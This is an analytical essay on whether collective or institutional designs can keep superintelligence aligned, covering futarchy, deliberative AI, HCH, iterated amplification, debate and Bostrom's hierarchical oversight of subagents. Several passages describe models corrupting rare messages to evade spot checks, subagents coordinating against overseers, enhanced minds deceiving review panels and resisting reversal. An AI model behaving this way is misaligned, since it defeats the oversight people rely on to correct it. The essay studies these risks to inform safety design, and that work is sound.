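Under futarchy, nearly all of the difficulty of making a collective friendly lies in the welfare index. If the index leaves out foreigners, the markets will favour any policy that makes citizens slightly better off, even if it harms foreigners. Hanson suggests starting from national income and adding things like leisure and the environment, and he replies that representatives could revise the index when they notice omissions. He also points out that every government needs some idea of welfare, and that writing it down at least lets voters argue about it. This is a reasonable defence of futarchy against present governments, but it is less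 reassuring for a superintelligence, because better markets would find more policies that raise the index without helping anyone, and representatives might notice too late.

The bets also account poorly for the risk of extinction. Suppose a policy has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise the index to 102. If extinction counts as zero, the expected index is 0.9 × 102 = 91.8. But traders can't collect winnings or pay losses after everyone is dead, so they have no reason to lower their price, and the contract could still trade at £102. A futarchy would need some other way to veto such policies, which are the ones that matter most here.

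Another objection is that conditional prices don't measure causal effects. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak in ten years. Without the tax, the index would be 106 if the economy is strong and 96 if it is weak, and the tax would lower it by one point in either case. Suppose also that ministers make the final decision and know something about the economy's prospects that traders don't, so they pass the tax 80 per cent of the time if the economy will be strong but only 20 per cent of the time if it will be weak. Traders should then expect an index of 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 95 = 103 if the tax passes and 0.2 × 106 + 0.8 × 96 = 98 if it fails. The harmful tax appears to raise the index by five points because ministers are more likely to pass it when the economy will be strong.

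Hanson's main reply is that the prices should determine the decision, and that anyone with inside knowledge should be able to trade before it is made. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that the problem remains even then, because the passing of a policy can reveal what other traders knew. Hanson called this a minor flaw and suggested deciding a few cases at random. If only a coin toss could pass the tax, a strong economy would be no more likely with the tax than without it, so the prices would be £100 and £101 and would show the true cost. But the state would then sometimes adopt policies that everyone expected to be harmful, which seems tolerable for small grants but not for wars. If trades counted only in the random cases, most would also be refunded, leaving traders little reason to do research.

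A rich company could also try to buy a favourable decision by bidding up the price. Hanson replies that other traders could then profit by betting against the company. He, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a 2006 laboratory market by paying some traders to push the price up. The prices stayed about as accurate as before, because the other traders expected the manipulation and corrected for it. Traders might not correct the price as well for a regulation that only a few specialists understand, especially if the company will gain far more from the regulation than it can lose on its bets.

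Real trials of futarchy have mostly taken place on blockchain networks, where organisations can run markets cheaply and carry out the result automatically. MetaDAO, founded in 2023, uses conditional markets in its own token to decide on proposals. In 2025 Optimism, another blockchain organisation, ran a contest with play money in which traders predicted which projects would attract the most deposits, and the traders' top five received grants. The traders greatly overestimated the growth of the projects they chose, but play money gave them less reason to be careful, so this isn't strong evidence against futarchy. Both organisations used simple financial measures, so neither tested whether people can write down a good measure of welfare.

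### Measuring what people want

Futarchy lets legislators choose the goal in advance. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that an institution instead determine its goal by asking the people it affects. They note that today's most powerful systems are institutions such as governments and firms, and they want these institutions, and later advanced AI, to serve the "will of humanity". A local council would consult only the people it affects.

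Konya and colleagues take their idea of will from Thomas Hobbes, who described it as the last desire or aversion before an action. A person's will consists of the preferences about possible futures that the person has thought about and would act on, so idly scrolling through social media doesn't count. They represent these preferences as a table with one row per person and one column per item, such as a wish, a value or a vision of a city. Each cell contains a number for how well the item fits the person's will.

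To score a possible future for one person, the method multiplies the number in each of that person's cells by how well the future matches the item, then adds up the results. Suppose Ann gives "clinics open at night" 0.9 and "no tax rise" 0.3, while Bob gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A future with night clinics (+1) and higher taxes (−1) scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for Ann and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for Bob.

The institution should then choose the action

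a* = argmaxₐ Σ_τ Σₓ P(x at time τ | present state, a) · φ(x, w).

Here w is the whole table as measured now, x is a possible state of the world, and φ is how well that state fits everyone's wills. P is the probability of x at a future time τ if the institution takes action a. The formula averages φ over what might happen, adds up the averages for all future times, and picks the action with the highest total. For a single moment, an action with a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 0 scores 7, which beats a guaranteed 6. The institution has to measure people's wills, list its options, predict their effects, judge the outcomes and then act. Konya and colleagues think democracies, firms and the United Nations already do all of this to some extent.

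The formula doesn't specify φ, the rule for turning everyone's wishes into one number. Ann and Bob's scores add up to zero, so adding them gives no reason to choose or reject the night clinics, while protecting whoever loses most would mean rejecting them. Konya and colleagues deliberately take no position on which rule is right. They suggest that Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle when people can change their minds through discussion. That is true if discussion brings people closer together, but otherwise somebody still has to choose how much Bob's taxes count against Ann's clinics.

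The table is also too large to fill in. Konya and colleagues imagine every person on Earth contributing one item, then judging one item every ten seconds for a year without sleep. Together, people would complete about 0.04 per cent of the table, and finishing it would take more than 30 lifetimes. A larger population makes this worse, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of people, while the time available to answer grows only in proportion to that number. Konya and colleagues therefore propose using AI to predict most of the entries from the few that people supply, checking its predictions against answers withheld from it, and letting people inspect what it has predicted about them. Most of the measured will of humanity would still be a model's guess at what people want, and a biased model could change the institution's goal even if nobody's wants had changed.

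Judging all future states by people's present wishes removes one reason to manipulate them, since the institution can't improve today's score by persuading them to want less tomorrow. But a very capable institution might notice that if people's wishes change, the next measurement will make it stop pursuing the current ones. It could therefore have a reason to keep people from changing their minds, or to avoid measuring again, much as Bostrom expects an agent to protect its goals. Konya and colleagues expect wills to change constantly, so they would presumably want to prevent both, but the formula alone doesn't.

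The formula also gives institutions no reason to adopt it. Konya and colleagues give two cases in which public opinion had an effect. Taiwan used Polis, an online discussion tool, when it made rules for ride-sharing, and the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to support peacemaking in Libya. (Konya works for Remesh.) In both cases officials chose to ask and could have ignored the answer. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways to govern technology, argues in its founding paper that institutions have to act on collective values as well as understand them, and that most technology start-ups depend on investors who want rapid growth. It proposes a "CI corporation" that limits what investors can earn, and suggests that firms could elect their boards democratically or replace a board member with a process for collective decisions. It also acknowledges that many such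 mechanisms lack evidence of how well they work in different settings.

### AI as a mediator

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common position. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

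Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That is a modest advantage, but human mediators are expensive, and software could serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment measured whether people liked and agreed with the statements. It didn't test whether the statements were wise, and a group can agree on something that harms people outside it. No government had to act on the statements either.

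Since then, researchers have mostly worked on scale. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that Tessler and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026 using political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that participation, quality and equality are hard to achieve together. *Habermolt* identifies human attention as the remaining limit, because AI speeds up mediation but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It therefore explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

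This would save a lot of time, but it could lose what people gain from deliberating. Someone who listens to an opponent may change her mind, whereas a representative based only on her earlier opinions can only predict whether she would. Less ambitious tools have a related problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes that people talk to an AI to clarify their own views before they meet others, and warns that the AI might interfere with their thinking or that they might rely on it too much. If millions of people used the same model, it could push all of them slightly in one direction, and the result would look like consensus.

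### Do human members make a group humane?

In VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence*, Rosenberg argues that a superintelligence made of people would be safer than an artificial one because human values and interests would be "inherent at every level". In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl thinks of superintelligence as a self-regulating system that includes people and nature. He says digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

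History counts against the simple claim that a collective will be friendly because its members are human. The companies that ran the Atlantic slave trade were made up of people at every level, many of whom had ordinary human values towards their families and neighbours, but the people they enslaved had no say in what the companies did. Members bring their own values into a group, and those values may include indifference to everyone outside it. The same is true of a swarm, whose members are whoever logs in, and of any institution that measures only what its citizens want.

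Human members provide some protection because they can recognise a monstrous order and refuse to carry it out. This works best when members understand what the whole group is doing and can stop it. In a conversational swarm, each person sees only a handful of others, and ideas with strong support spread faster than ideas with little. If one member in 35 has a moral objection, most of the group will hear it only if an AI agent judges it worth passing on. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that discussion can rescue an unpopular idea, and in one IQ question the right answer did overtake an early favourite. But a puzzle has a right answer that people can recognise once someone explains it. In another of their experiments, 80 people discussed presidential candidates and settled on a favourite within six minutes, but their speed doesn't show that they chose well.

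The protection may also shrink as these groups become more capable. People read slowly and need sleep, so the easiest way to improve a human collective is to give more of its work to machines. Rosenberg's (2025) description of collective superintelligence already includes AI agents as participants alongside people, and *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) studies such agents on his company's platform. Konya and colleagues need AI to predict most of what people want. A group that reached Bostrom's threshold this way might have millions of human members who understood little of what it was doing. Weyl's feedback would then depend on whether those people could still notice problems and make the machines change course.

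## Can a superhuman answer be built from many small human judgements?

A collective that hands its work to machines might keep human values if the machines did only what its members would have done. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) describes an extreme version of this idea. He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can in effect consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It was the best way he knew to say precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be.

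### Hugh's bureaucracy

Suppose a city asks Hugh which of two designs for a public transport system is better, and gives him one day to answer. He asks one copy of himself which design would be more useful, another which would cost more, and a third what could go wrong. The copy working on costs asks further copies about construction, maintenance and damage to the landscape. Each copy also has one day. Hugh and his copies form a tree, and the questions get smaller at each level until a copy can answer without help. The answers then pass back up the tree to Hugh.

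In Christiano's definition the tree never ends. A commenter on his post noticed that many different sets of answers might satisfy this definition. If every Hugh repeated the machine's answer, any answer would fit. A tree with a bottom level avoids this problem, because somebody there has to answer without help.

In the basic version, each copy answers one question and then stops. Christiano also described a stronger version, in which copies remember earlier exchanges, answer follow-up questions, and can put one another in touch with copies elsewhere in the tree. This is more like a real office, where people can go back to a colleague and ask what she meant.

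HCH is an idealised institution. It has delegation and division of labour, but no careerists or rival departments. Its members all have the same values, so they don't have to decide how much Ann's interests count against Bob's, but whoever chose Hugh has in effect already decided that for everyone else.

Christiano hoped the whole would share Hugh's goals because he thought bad goals result from particular optimisation pressures, such as training a system to get a high score by any available means. He didn't argue that good parts always make a good whole. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that added ability without adding pressure, and repeat. He also recognised that a more guarded Hugh would be more likely to produce a system that reflects Hugh's interests, but that the system would be less capable. He did not know whether a prudent person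 could have both safety and ability.

### Training an AI to imitate the tree

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a practical substitute called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, several copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to predict the combined answer.

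At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns those. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and the model learns the harder ones too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification and combines it with oversight, in which the person and the model together also inspect the model during training.

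Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model had to work out where a number ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find where 5 goes after sixteen steps, it helps to ask where 5 goes after eight, and then where the resulting number goes after eight more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples.

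These results don't show whether people can split up a question about transport policy, because a hand-written program did the splitting. Christiano and colleagues admit this, but they argue that coordinating copies of a model should be easier than running a human team. They say the copies have no conflicting preferences and can work one after another if the task can't be divided into parallel parts. The collaboration can also be very inefficient, since the model still has something to learn from if ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one.

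The model trained to imitate the tree doesn't keep its structure. It may learn faster shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. But any argument that the tree has good goals applies to the model only as far as the model imitates the tree faithfully.

### How small errors add up

In the toy problem with 64 numbers, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer required several correct answers from the level below. A simple calculation shows how serious this could be in a large tree. Suppose Hugh asks ten sub-questions, each copy asks ten more, and this continues for four levels. The tree then contains

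1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

judgements. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the final answer, the chance of a correct answer is 0.999 to the power 11,111, or about one in 67,000.

Voting makes errors much rarer. If three copies make each judgement separately and the majority wins, a point in the tree fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. But voting can't remove a mistake that all three share, which is also a problem with reviewers that are copies of one model.

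| Assumptions | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| One judgement at each point, 0.1% independent error | 0.0015% |
| Majority of three at each point | 97% |
| Majority of three, plus a 0.01% shared error at each point | 32% |
| One judgement at each point, but every answer survives two wrong sub-answers out of ten | 99.9% |

The last row drops the assumption that every judgement matters. Three or more of ten sub-answers would be wrong at once about once in eight million times, so the tree fails almost only when the Hugh at the top makes a mistake himself. Many real questions can likewise be answered correctly despite a few mistakes. One transport plan can still be better than another even if somebody has misjudged the cost of repainting the stations. In a long proof or a computer program, though, one wrong line may make the whole thing fail.

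The first three rows may also be too pessimistic because they assume that nobody notices a bad answer from a lower level. All four rows are optimistic because they assume that each question divides cleanly into ten others and that a person can answer the smallest ones in the time allowed.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's plan at length in 2018, and Christiano answered him point by point. They agreed that a group of well-meaning members can have harmful goals. Yudkowsky called the tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside has no say in what the replies mean, such as which dish to order at a restaurant. Similarly, a bureaucracy of kind people could carry out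 a plan that none of them understood, and their kindness would not affect it.

He also doubted that insight divides into short pieces. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He asked how people who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening could invent it before their time runs out. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. If they did produce advanced mathematics, he expected them to do it by operating an algorithm they didn't understand, as in the Chinese room.

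Christiano replied that people with little time would still eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiment. Part of their disagreement was about the time limit. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but Christiano's method needs very many examples of human work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Real science also continues after individual scientists die, but each scientist spends many years learning what earlier ones found.

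Another objection was that the tree might contain an optimiser that none of the copies intended. Suppose the copies, without quite realising it, carry out a search that generates millions of possible answers and keeps the ones they approve of most. If the search is much more capable than the copies, it will find answers that exploit weaknesses in their judgement. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". He said amplification works only if a system can gain ability without this kind of search, which he thought depends on how far thinking can be decomposed.

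Yudkowsky's last major worry was that the AI would imitate people imperfectly. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. In a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, an untrustworthy model might need to corrupt only a billion of them, or one in a million, so spot checks would rarely catch it. A model able to imitate people perfectly would probably have to be smarter than any of them, so its builders would need a safe superintelligence before they could start.

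Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He hoped a smarter overseer with access to the model's internal workings could detect hidden side effects, and that other methods could find the situations where the model would fail worst. He wanted imperfect copies to be less competent without being less safe, and he acknowledged these were hard problems. They are harder to deal with than the random errors in the calculation above, because a clever search could select the mistakes that most people would fall for.

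### Experiments with people

This approach assumes that people can solve a complex problem by splitting it into parts that make sense on their own. Ought, a research organisation, called this idea factored cognition and tested it. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem.

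The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Lack of time may therefore partly explain many of the failures. In the most revealing case, a chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem. An error in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, and made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

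Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind. They did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and the players might have improved with practice. A relay is also a chain, whereas in HCH each copy gets its own question and can ignore the rest of the tree.

Ought (2020) ran an experiment closer to the tree, in which people evaluated arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with sub-claims and short quotations to support it. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Other people then judged one step each without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The method rejected the whole claim if they found even one step unlikely to be valid.

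For 49 claims with two levels of argument, the method at its best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when people saw the claim without an argument. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and with other settings accuracy fell to between 55 and 59 per cent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle.

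These arguments averaged about four steps. If the judges' errors were independent, accepting 10 of 24 true claims would correspond, very roughly, to accepting each sound step 81 per cent of the time. That is far below the 99.9 per cent in the calculation above, and a tree of 11,111 such judgements would almost certainly fail unless most of them had no effect on the final answer.

Some mistakes came from splitting the text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations from a review called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to convey.

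### Is the trouble selfishness or coordination?

In a 2022 essay that he called a rant and warned was one-sided, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said the relay experiment had failed just as anyone with experience of a real company would expect. He repeated a participant's story that the shared notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. His account is harsher than Goldhaber and Evans's, and one failed experiment can't show that other ways of dividing the work would also fail.

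Wentworth's general argument is better. He argued that bureaucracies work badly because coordination is difficult, even though most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. This was his answer to defenders of HCH, who say that it avoids office politics because every member is honestly trying to help. A business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contract law usually produce a worse contract than a business owner who knows contract law herself. He granted that factories and competitive markets divide some problems well, but said that a plan for aligning AI would have to divide nearly all problems.

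The researcher Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient nearly always assume that people have different interests, whereas copies of one person don't, and that HCH has unlimited labour for detailed work. Wentworth answered that, in his experience, start-ups of about 20 people still had plenty of coordination problems, even though most of those people shared a goal and didn't compete for credit. Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the coronavirus pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks. They saved most of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price helped because people could see from it how much their choices affected the others, which they couldn't easily have worked out for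 themselves.

Wentworth seems right that shared values don't remove the need to move information around. He also described how a tree of honest people could go wrong. Someone far down ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. If one member in a thousand produced such a message, a tree of 11,111 people would contain about eleven of them, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top, even though nobody meant to select it.

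### Debate between AIs

Checking a whole tree is wasteful if most of it is uncontroversial. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs debate instead. One AI divides its answer into smaller claims, the other picks a claim it considers false, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until a person can settle it. The debate follows a single path through the tree, so in a four-level tree it visits five points instead of 11,111. A debate over a large change to a computer program might come down to which version of a library is installed.

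Earlier experiments revealed a weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters know that one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater loses because neither can tell which.

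In the new protocol, a prover, Alice, divides the claim as before, but her opponent, Bob, now estimates the probability of each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she earns a reward if the next round proves her right. In the example, Bob can give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice can't do better than guess, so she earns very little.

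Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if she can answer all the sub-questions and her argument is stable. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward low, whatever she does and even if her argument is unstable. Stability means that if every sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug support its effectiveness, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4.

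The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. The results are purely mathematical, so they don't show how real AI systems would behave in such a debate. They also depend on the person at the end judging correctly. Bob's work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so Hugh's ten-way splits would be impractical.

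The error calculation depended on whether every judgement matters, and stability makes that question precise. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a tree of depth d. With four levels, that is one part in 100,000 when ρ is 10, compared with about one in 1,000 when ρ is 4. Bob must estimate finely enough that his errors don't outweigh this reward, which takes nearly 10,000 times as much computation when ρ is 10 as when it is 4.

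Many safety claims are fragile. For example, "Nothing in this plan is dangerous" is false if any part of the plan is dangerous. The protocol tends to reject an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true. The claim that a plan is safe is much easier to defend if the plan has ten safeguards, any one of which would prevent disaster, because that claim has a ρ of 1.

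## Can an AI's internal organisation keep its goals on course?

Hugh's copies never become more intelligent, so gains in intelligence can't change what they want. Bostrom considers a system whose members keep gaining ability, where any gain might damage their motives. His proposal, which he calls institution design, is for intelligent systems made up of subagents, parts that are themselves capable of agency. What the whole system wants depends on what its subagents want and how they work together, so its builders can influence its goals by choosing how to organise them.

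A group can act against the wishes of all its members, as the company with the safety device might. Bostrom's more extreme example is a totalitarian state that everybody hates. It survives because it stops its citizens from coordinating, and anyone who revolts alone ends up worse off than someone who complies. Perhaps an organisation could likewise behave well even if its members cared little about doing good.

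### Inside the agent or outside it

Bostrom divides methods for controlling a superintelligence into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or placing it among rivals who would punish misconduct. Motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. A billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation can use both. She shapes its goals by writing its purpose into the bylaws and appointing directors who share that purpose. If that fails, the foundation still has a reason to obey the law, because the state could fine it or close it down.

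Institution design concerns a system's internal organisation, comparable to a foundation's board rather than the courts outside it, so Bostrom classes it as motivation selection. A project could use this method even in a badly governed world, because it would only have to organise its own system.

It can be hard to say what counts as inside the AI system. Bostrom calls it capability control when people control the top layer of software overseers, but motivation selection when those overseers control other layers of software. A worker program that obeys only because an overseer could delete it hasn't acquired good motives. The system as a whole then has a good goal only while the overseers control the workers, which seems less secure than a goal the workers share.

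### Enhancing a few members at a time

Bostrom thinks the method is most plausible when the subagents start out with decent, human-like motives, and his main example uses whole brain emulations. An emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Scientists would make one by scanning the brain in fine detail and reproducing its workings on a computer. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) cited a 2008 roadmap whose estimates suggested that emulating one might be feasible by the middle of this century.

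An emulation of a kind person would presumably start out kind, so nobody would have to write human values in computer code. But an imperfect scan might preserve someone's intellect and lose part of their personality, and later enhancements might change their motives. Engineers might correct this with the digital equivalent of drugs such as MDMA, which may temporarily increase empathy in people, though its effects vary a lot. Bostrom worries that moral objections to experimenting on emulations could delay this research until emulations had become dangerously capable.

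Institution design offers another safeguard. Suppose a project runs 1,000 emulations and has found a way to improve their memory. It makes the change in 20 of them, and a panel of the others studies the results. If the panel finds nothing wrong, the rest can have the enhancement too. If the 20 have become callous or power-hungry, they get no further enhancements and no part in important decisions, and the project might pause them or restore them from earlier copies. The enhancement has given them some advantage, but they are too few to take over easily. The project then moves on to the next enhancement.

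At each step, the reviewers judge minds only slightly more capable than their own. But by the thirtieth step, reviewers who have been enhanced 29 times may all share a fault that they can't see. Bostrom therefore suggests keeping some unmodified emulations on the panel and allowing the other members' enhancements to be reviewed and reversed even many steps later.

Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) had proposed a simpler arrangement for AI. *agi chaining*, a short LessWrong article, describes it as a sequence in which people check a first AI that they can understand, that AI checks a slightly more advanced one, and so on. Each AI must be simple enough for the one before it to understand, which makes development slow. Armstrong also thought the result would probably fall far short of the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from present human values. In a pure chain, a fault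 that gets past one check may never be examined by a reviewer without that fault, a gap that Bostrom's unmodified reviewers are meant to fill.

### The risk over fifty steps

Bostrom gives no figures for how safe this would be, but a calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes 50 enhancements, that each has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting those who receive it, and that the panel catches 90 per cent of corruptions. The chance that an enhancement is corrupting and still passes is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Over 50 independent steps, the chance that at least one corruption gets through is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent.

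| Share of corruptions that the panel catches | Chance that at least one gets through in 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 99% at the first step, falling steadily to 50% at the last | 47% |

The last row represents Bostrom's main doubt about the method. The project can check only on existing minds that its tests work, but it must then use them on more capable minds, which may be better at deceiving them.

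His remedy is to take small steps and test for a long time, but small steps don't automatically reduce the risk. If the project divides the same work into 100 enhancements, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of corruption, and the panel still catches 90 per cent, the total risk remains 22 per cent. Smaller steps would reduce it if the panel could judge similar minds more accurately, which seems likely, or if halving the size of an enhancement cut its risk by more than half.

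Repeated review could help much more. Suppose the panel re-examines everyone at each later step and has an even chance of finding any hidden fault each time. The chance that a fault remains after the fiftieth step is then about 1 per cent. But this assumes that the panel misses faults by chance. If it misses one corruption in ten because no reviewer can recognise that kind, repeating the review won't help, and the risk stays at 22 per cent.

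### Weaker overseers and stronger workers

Subagents that can plan may also behave well during a test just to pass it. Bostrom therefore wants supervision to continue during normal work, and proposes a hierarchy in which each level watches a somewhat more capable level below it. The least capable members have the most authority, and the humans who own the system are at the top. He compares this arrangement to a demented king with an incompetent court, whose mediocre officials govern a capable people.

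To estimate the cost, he imagines one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. With 1,024 workers, the system needs 512 overseers at the first level, then 256, and so on up to a single one. That makes 1,023 overseers, so supervision roughly doubles the size of the system. More generally, if each level has a fraction r as many members as the level below, then the number of overseers per worker can't exceed

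r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r).

For r = 1/2, this is 1, so the extra cost is at most 100 per cent. For r = 1/3, the limit is 50 per cent. Raising r to 2/3 for closer supervision would increase it to 200 per cent. Less capable overseers may need less computing power. If each one costs 20 per cent less to run than a member of the level below, the limit for r = 1/2 falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67 per cent.

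A hierarchy with fewer overseers per worker also has fewer levels, which is a less obvious drawback. Supervising 729 workers takes six levels if each level has a third as many members as the one below, while supervising 1,024 workers takes ten if each has half as many. If the difference in ability between the human owners and the workers is the same in both cases, each overseer in the shorter hierarchy has to supervise minds that are further ahead of its own. Bostrom leaves open whether overseers must also look two or three levels down to make sure that the ones directly below them are doing their jobs.

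Such an arrangement seems unlikely to last among humans. If the owners found that most of their brilliant workers were corrupt and tried to undo years of enhancements, the workers would have good reason to resist. Bostrom remarks that chimpanzees don't govern us. But he thinks the outcome is less clear with software workers, because their overseers could have powers that no dictator has ever had. They could record everything a worker did while staying unseen, pause it, restore an earlier version, test it in simulated situations, and perhaps read its thoughts.

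These powers help only if the overseer understands what it sees. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how AI could make institutions last for millions of years, suggests giving less capable overseers more time and greater numbers. Several fast reviewers, each slightly less capable than the worker, could examine each of its decisions together. The study also distinguishes judging whether a decision is the best one from judging whether it is catastrophic. For example, a worker might spend months designing a machine, while copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject had to approve each new design. The copies might notice that the machine was a weapon, even though they couldn't tell whether it was the best possible machine.

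That is a more realistic job for a weak overseer, though some disasters look harmless to anyone who doesn't understand the plan. Inspecting the worker's mind directly might catch these. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that a team at OpenAI had to do a great deal of work to understand a small part of one neural network, and expresses the hope that AI could take over this work. The overseer would then have to trust the AI that did the inspecting.

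Bostrom has other doubts about the hierarchy. Superintelligent subagents might coordinate with little or no communication, because each could work out what the others would do. A rule against private messages wouldn't stop this, and an overseer might join in. The hierarchy also adds parts that could fail in ways a single agent can't. For example, someone who gained control of the special police could punish or delete everyone below them.

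The people at the top are a further risk. Bostrom notes that a few people could control the whole structure, and that power might corrupt them. A loyal hierarchy would not protect everyone else from them.

Bostrom thinks that a well-funded project without close rivals could afford to double its computing costs, but that a project in a race might not. If a project spends a month testing each of 50 enhancements, it will need more than four years, while a rival that spends a week on each will finish in less than one.

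### The treatment of subagents

Bostrom admits this institution sounds like a North Korean labour camp. In case its emulations have the moral status of people, he suggests using only volunteers, who could withdraw at any time. The project would store those who withdrew and promise to restart them under much better conditions after the dangerous period. Those who stayed would have comfortable virtual homes and plenty of time for sleep and recreation. The promise would have to be honest, so the project couldn't give its emulations an artificial fear of being paused and then treat their decision to stay as consent. This costs money, which a project in a race may be unwilling to spend.

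The right to leave also makes the institution harder to run. If the original emulations grew tired of reviewing their increasingly strange descendants and withdrew, the panel would lose the members it needed most. The project could start fresh copies of them, but only if the originals had agreed beforehand.

An entirely artificial system might avoid part of the problem by consulting several points of view before each decision without making any of them a complete mind. Bostrom thinks this would capture some of the benefits of an institution, but that without separate subagents it would be difficult to try out a change, watch how it affects behaviour and then reverse it.

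### Human-like or artificial subagents?

Bostrom can't decide which kind of subagent suits the method better. Social scientists have studied humans for a long time and still can't predict when revolutions will break out. It seems optimistic to expect better predictions about enhanced humans, and even more optimistic to expect them about artificial minds unlike any that people have dealt with.

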